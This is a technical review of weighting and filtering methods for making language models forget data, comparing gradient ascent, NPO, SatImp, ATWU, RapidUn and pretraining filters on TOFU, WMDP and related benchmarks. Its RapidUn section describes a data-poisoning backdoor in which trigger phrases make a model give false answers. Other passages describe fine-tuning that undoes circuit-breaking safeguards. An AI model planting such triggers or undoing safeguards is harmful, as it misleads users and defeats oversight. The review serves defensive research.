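Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. Each token therefore has its own loss, so a developer who wants the model to forget something can weight whole documents, answers or single tokens. Most unlearning methods for language models aim at complete forgetting, and their weights are update weights. Binary removal is most likely to work before training, when a developer can leave the flagged text out.

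### Why equal weights wreck a model

Gradient ascent gives every token in the forget set a weight of 1, but it pushes some tokens' scores down much harder than others. A model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the gradient of ln p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. In ordinary training, this makes the updates shrink as the model learns the token and p approaches 1. In gradient ascent, it makes the updates weakest for the tokens that most need forgetting. A firmly memorised token with p = 0.99 gets a gradient of size 0.01, while a token that the model has already forgotten, with p = 0.01, gets one of size 0.99.

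The method therefore acts mostly on tokens that need no more unlearning, and its loss has no lower limit at which it would stop. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse, in which forgetting improves briefly before the model's utility drops to zero and the model writes gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. A model is first fine-tuned on all the authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors exist nowhere else, making a retrained model for comparison takes little compute. It only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining authors. TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a statistical test that compares the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. Zhang and colleagues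 count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then finds no significant difference between the two. When the model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then got rapidly worse. A developer could stop early, but the best step to stop at varied from task to task without a clear pattern.

### A weight that fades as the model forgets

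Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which is the one to forget. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the whole answer, and p_ref the probability that the original model gave to it. The loss for one answer is

(2/β) ln(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

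where β is a setting above 0. To see what a training step does, write r for (p/p_ref)^β. The slope of r is βr times the slope of ln p, so the slope of the loss is

(2/β) × βr/(1 + r) × slope of ln p = 2r/(1 + r) × slope of ln p

Gradient ascent follows the slope of ln p with a weight of 1. NPO follows the same slope with the weight

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

At the start p equals p_ref, so the weight is 1. It falls as the answer becomes less likely.

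| Fall in the answer's probability | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10-fold | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 100-fold | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Million-fold | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 20 tokens becomes half as likely, the answer becomes about a million times less likely. At β = 1, NPO would therefore give a long answer almost no weight even while each token was still fairly likely. As β approaches 0, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

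Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier with nearly unrelated forget samples, the model's distance from the original grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. With all constants set to 1, a thousand steps would move the model a distance of 1,000 under gradient ascent and about 7 under NPO.

On TOFU, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 and preserved most of the model's utility when 10% of the authors had to be forgotten. With a larger factor on the retain-set loss, its forget quality also stayed above 0.05 at 50% and 90%. Like FaLW's weights for images, NPO's weight responds to how much the model has forgotten, but NPO measures this against the original model, so the weight doesn't account for how likely a retrained model would be to give the answer.

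### Which tokens should count most

NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, although most tokens don't contain the information to be forgotten. For example, one TOFU answer describes where a fictional geologist studied. The model should forget the names of the universities but keep the ordinary English around them.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two reasons to give a token more weight. Importance weighting favours tokens that carry the fact to be forgotten. The team tested this by having four members label the tokens in TOFU by hand, then giving important tokens a weight of 0.7 and the rest 0.3. Saturation weighting favours tokens to which the model still assigns a high probability. A token with probability p gets a weight of p/(p + 1), so its weight shrinks as unlearning lowers p.

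Importance and saturation weighting conflict. Names and dates are harder to predict than grammar, so important tokens tend to have low probabilities, and saturation gives such tokens little weight. Yang and colleagues replaced the hand-made labels with (1 − p)^β for importance and used p^β for saturation, where p is the token's probability. Their method, SatImp, multiplies the two, giving a weight of p⁵(1 − p) on TOFU.

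| Token's probability | Gradient ascent | Saturation, β = 1 | Importance, β = 1 | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0655 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0156 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.000009 |

SatImp gives the most weight to tokens to which the model assigns a probability of 5/6. It gives little weight to tokens with a probability near 1, which often serve a grammatical role, and almost none to a token once it has become unlikely.

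Yang and colleagues write that saturation retains more and importance forgets more completely, but their table of results for forgetting 1% of TOFU shows the opposite. With the language model LLaMA-2-7B, importance scored higher on retained material (0.408 against 0.386), and saturation scored lower on forgotten material (0.057 against 0.092). The figures for a smaller model show the same reversal. Someone may have swapped two rows of the table. The combination of the two scored 0.428 on retained material and 0.065 on forgotten material, so it retained the most whether or not the rows were swapped.

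These figures are extraction scores, which measure how much of an answer a model can still reproduce. The score should stay high for retained authors and fall for forgotten ones. The next table gives the main results for LLaMA-2-7B on the same task. Every method in it also trained on retained data.

| Method | Extraction score, retained | Extraction score, forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.853 | 0.855 |
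| Gradient ascent | 0.482 | 0.094 |
| NPO | 0.669 | 0.106 |
| Saturation alone (WGA) | 0.760 | 0.055 |
| SatImp | 0.803 | 0.058 |

Most of the improvement over gradient ascent comes from using a weight that fades. Adding the importance factor raises the score on retained data by another 0.04 and leaves the score on forgotten data about the same.

A model can have a low extraction score and still differ from a retrained one. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, NPO's forget quality was 0.016, while SatImp's was around 10⁻¹⁸, about the same as the original model's. By this test, SatImp made the model no harder to tell from the retrained one. Yang and colleagues consider forget quality a poor measure, because a model can stop reproducing the text without matching the retrained one. Their reply is fair if the aim is to keep the text from coming out, but not if it is to match a model that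 never saw the text.

### A harder test with hazardous knowledge

TOFU's facts are few and isolated. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone to build weapons, and this knowledge overlaps with ordinary science. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 0.25. Researchers usually measure utility with MMLU, a general knowledge test in 57 subjects that also has four options per question. Yang and colleagues report:

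| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Saturation alone (WGA) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| SatImp | 0.25 | 0.32 |

SatImp reduced the biology score to chance level, but the MMLU score fell almost as far. The model lost about four fifths of its general knowledge, measured as the MMLU score above the 0.25 expected from guessing. NPO preserved nearly all of the model's general knowledge but removed less than a third of its biology knowledge. None of these weightings removed the biology knowledge while preserving general knowledge.

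Part of the reason is probably that Yang and colleagues ran this test with what they call forget-only regularisation. In the same test, RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of the flagged text, also left MMLU at 0.32. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to a model with almost the same starting scores, but also penalised any change in how the model represents retained text. MMLU then fell only from 0.58 to 0.57, while the biology score fell from 0.64 to 0.32. Protecting the retained text affected utility far more than any choice of weights on the forgotten text.

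### Picking tokens or weighting all of them

Yang and colleagues also compared hard and soft weighting, partly because Byrd and Lipton had found that weights can lose their effect in large networks. Hard weighting gives a weight of 1 to a fixed share of the tokens in each answer and 0 to the rest. It picks either the least likely tokens, the most likely ones or a random set. Hard weighting worked better than giving all tokens equal weight, but soft weighting worked better still.

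The parameter β controls how sharp the soft weights are, and a larger β concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. With saturation-based weights, a token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.5 at β = 1 but only 0.03 at β = 5, so its influence on the update fades much sooner. Sharper weights improved retention but weakened forgetting, while flatter weights had the opposite effect. Weighting individual tokens generally balanced forgetting and retention better than weighting whole answers or batches.

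This comparison does not show whether partial weights are better than binary ones. The hard version always gives full weight to the same share of tokens, however much the model has already forgotten, so the pressure to forget never weakens. The soft version may have done better because it reduces that pressure as the model forgets, rather than because its weights lie between 0 and 1.

In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) reason that the ideal choice of tokens is binary, because each token either belongs to the secret or is part of the language. The test, they reason, is whether the model can suppress the token without getting worse on retained text. Their method, ATWU, learns this distinction during unlearning. A small scorer assigns each token a value between 0 and 1 based on the model's internal representation of it. All tokens start at 0.5. One penalty pushes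 the values towards 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near a chosen share, since otherwise the scorer could select nothing or everything. Training alternates between the scorer and the model.

They then tested two ways of choosing tokens, each with two kinds of forget loss. The reference labels in the table are binary labels that they treat as correct. The saturated loss is p^β ln p, whose effect fades as the model forgets. It is lowest at p = e^(−1/β), so β sets the probability at which the loss stops lowering p, which is 0.37 for β = 1 and 0.007 for β = 0.2. The net score is the percentage drop in performance on forgotten authors minus the percentage drop on retained ones. The model has one billion parameters and forgets 10% of TOFU.

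| Choice of tokens | Net score, gradient ascent | Net score, saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | – | 41.5 |
| Learned by ATWU | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Reference labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Gradient ascent achieved little even with correct token labels, because it kept raising the loss on the selected tokens long after the model had forgotten them. Applying the saturated loss to every token did slightly better. The best result came from combining a binary choice of tokens with unlearning updates that weaken continuously. In this experiment, partial weights were needed to control how long to unlearn the tokens, but not to choose them.

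The full version of ATWU scored 78.1. It also uses each token's value in the exponent of the loss, which reduces the loss's effect on tokens whose scores are still uncertain.

The selection rules themselves can also be graded against these labels, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. ATWU's scorer reached 75 and SatImp's importance weights about 67. Saturation reached only 33, so a developer who picked tokens by that rule would do worse than one who picked at random. Saturation is useful for limiting how far unlearning goes, but its weakness at selecting tokens is another reason why picking the most likely tokens in the test by Yang and colleagues was a poor match for soft weights.

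### How far to trust these scores

With an eight-billion-parameter model on the same task, ATWU had a net score of 91.7, against 75.6 for SatImp and 43.0 for NPO. However, RMU, which uses no token weights, scored 85.9 when Yüce and colleagues tuned it as carefully as the newer methods, much better than earlier papers had reported. Some of the progress attributed to better weights may therefore reflect how carefully the competing methods were tuned. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, ATWU scored 58.7 and the runner-up, saturation alone, scored 51.9. All of these scores come from single runs, and a language model judged the answers.

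Measured forgetting also depends on how the questions are asked. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, count a fact as forgotten only if the model gets every paraphrase of the question wrong, including versions that follow a few unrelated questions and answers. Under this rule, accuracy on supposedly forgotten facts was up to 43% higher than with a single question. They also propose JensUn, which uses a loss with an upper limit to train the model to reply "No idea", and they report that it forgets more than rival methods while preserving utility. In the retest by Yüce and colleagues, JensUn forgot the most, with a net score of 88.3. But on ordinary requests, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 11% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

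### Dropping part of the forget set

If only some tokens carry the information to be forgotten, leaving out others should barely affect forgetting. Wang and colleagues masked random tokens in the WMDP forget set before unlearning. Forgetting hardly changed until they had masked about 30% of the tokens, then weakened noticeably. Rewriting the forget set with a language model, with or without a light watermark, made no real difference either.

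| Forget set for RMU | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.323 | 0.569 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 0.338 | 0.563 |
| Rewritten | 0.314 | 0.568 |
| Rewritten with a watermark | 0.313 | 0.569 |

More than 93% of the questions the models got wrong were the same in each case. To explain this, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to mark the tokens that matter most for biosecurity. Masking left 89% of them in place, and rewriting left 94.5%. Unlearning on these tokens alone worked about as well as unlearning on the full text.

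Binary selection can therefore discard much of a forget set without weakening the forgetting. In this case it did not improve utility, presumably because RMU was already protecting the retained text. The results also show that an unlearned model can behave very differently from a retrained one. When Wang and colleagues gave their models the start of a passage about vaccine delivery, the models continued it with strings of symbols and line breaks, whereas a model that had never read such passages would have written a sentence.

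### Weights fixed in advance

The weights in NPO, SatImp and ATWU change during unlearning. *RapidUn* instead computes one weight for each sample from influence estimates and keeps it fixed. A flagged sample gets more weight if it strongly influences the other flagged samples, and less if it influences retained ones. Retained samples get weights in the same way, and the weights in each set average 1.

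The test used an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 7,192 clean examples and 799 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples contained trigger phrases and taught the model to answer with science fiction, such as the claim that people acquire Bitcoin by telepathy. The unlearning methods used only about 40 of the poisoned examples and about 120 clean ones. An attack succeeds if a trigger still produces such an answer. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

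| Method | Attack success, known triggers | Attack success, new triggers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| Influence within each set only | 16.3% | 10.9% | 44.9 |
| Full *RapidUn* weights | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retraining on clean data | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

The second, third and fourth rows differ only in their weights, so this is one of the cleaner tests of soft weighting. Influence-based weights cut the success rate of known triggers by 10 percentage points without raising perplexity. Nine of those points came from influence within each set, so accounting for conflicts between forgotten and retained samples added little here.

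Retraining still did much better on every measure. On a larger dataset, it lowered the success of known triggers by 97 points, against 29 for *RapidUn*, but took 10 hours instead of 8 minutes. The comparison favours retraining, because the retrained model learned from data without any of the poisoned examples, while *RapidUn* started with about 5% of them identified. As Goel and colleagues found with images, deleting only a small part of the poison and retraining may not remove the backdoor at all.

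### Leaving the text out before training

All these methods start from a model that has already learned the material. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still names unintended damage to general ability as a central problem of unlearning by fine-tuning, because a language model stores different kinds of knowledge in the same parameters. Filtering avoids this problem by giving the flagged text a weight of 0 from the first step of training, which produces the model that unlearning tries to imitate.

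In the largest open test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strict version removed all flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which removed about half as many. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models trained for the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, so filtering did not shorten their training.

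O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. These models did no better than chance on WMDP questions without answer options, and somewhat better when the options were included. On the version with options, circuit breaking suppressed the answers more than filtering did. Circuit breaking is a strong unlearning method for trained models that disrupts their internal processing of harmful text.

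The main advantage of filtering was that it made the removed knowledge harder to teach back. Fine-tuning on related text usually undoes existing safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles made circuit breaking ineffective but had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the filtered models never learned.

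Filtered models still answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting a whole document to remove two sentences wastes the rest of it, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the related subject that the model should keep. A classifier labelled every token. They gave flagged tokens a weight of 0 in the loss and either left them visible as context or replaced them with a blank placeholder.

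One comparison of token filtering and document filtering used models with 521 million parameters and removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods left models equally ignorant of medicine, token filtering did less damage to their knowledge of biology. Deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents thus reduced over-unlearning without assigning partial weights to any data.

Filtering also became more effective as models grew. When flagged tokens were replaced, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed more than 7,000 times as much training to predict medical text about as well as a model trained on the full data. With document filtering, they needed about 30 times as much. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and answered health questions correctly a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable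 loss on the other MMLU subjects, including biology. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning attacks ten times as well as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

Both studies depend on finding the text to flag, and a model that learns efficiently may learn from only a few missed examples. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. They propose making the classifier flag more tokens when in doubt. With enough training compute, even a poor classifier could then be effective, though it would also flag more good text.

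The models are small by the standards of 2026, and filtering cannot answer a request that arrives after training.

### An early comparison of filtering and weighting

Neither study tried the soft alternative of keeping the flagged text at a small weight. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had tested it earlier on models with 124 million parameters. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer gave every sentence or line of code a reward R, higher for better text.

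Filtering dropped every document whose average reward fell below a threshold. Reward-weighted regression kept every document but multiplied each sentence's contribution by exp(R/β). For offensive language, the reward R runs from 0 for a clean sentence to −1 for a certainly offensive one. A certainly offensive sentence would keep 37% of its weight at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 0.1, which would almost delete it.

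Conditional training, a third approach, did best overall. It keeps all the text at full weight but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, and users then prompt the model with the "good" marker. This cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Only filtering was better at avoiding unwanted text, and only on code formatting, so filtering must also have beaten reward weighting on that task.

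The comparison was uneven because filtering worked on whole documents, while the other methods worked on sentences or lines. Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), acknowledges this. The mismatch probably put filtering at a disadvantage, given what Rathi and Radford found about finer filters.

Korbak and colleagues also argued that filtering out all undesirable text would severely limit a model's abilities, but O'Brien and colleagues did not observe this. The two filtering targets differ. Offensive language appears in text on every subject, and a model may need to have seen it to recognise it. Earlier studies found that toxicity filters made it harder to train a model to respond properly to toxic requests. Medical knowledge, by contrast, is confined to one subject, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better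 than an unfiltered model did.
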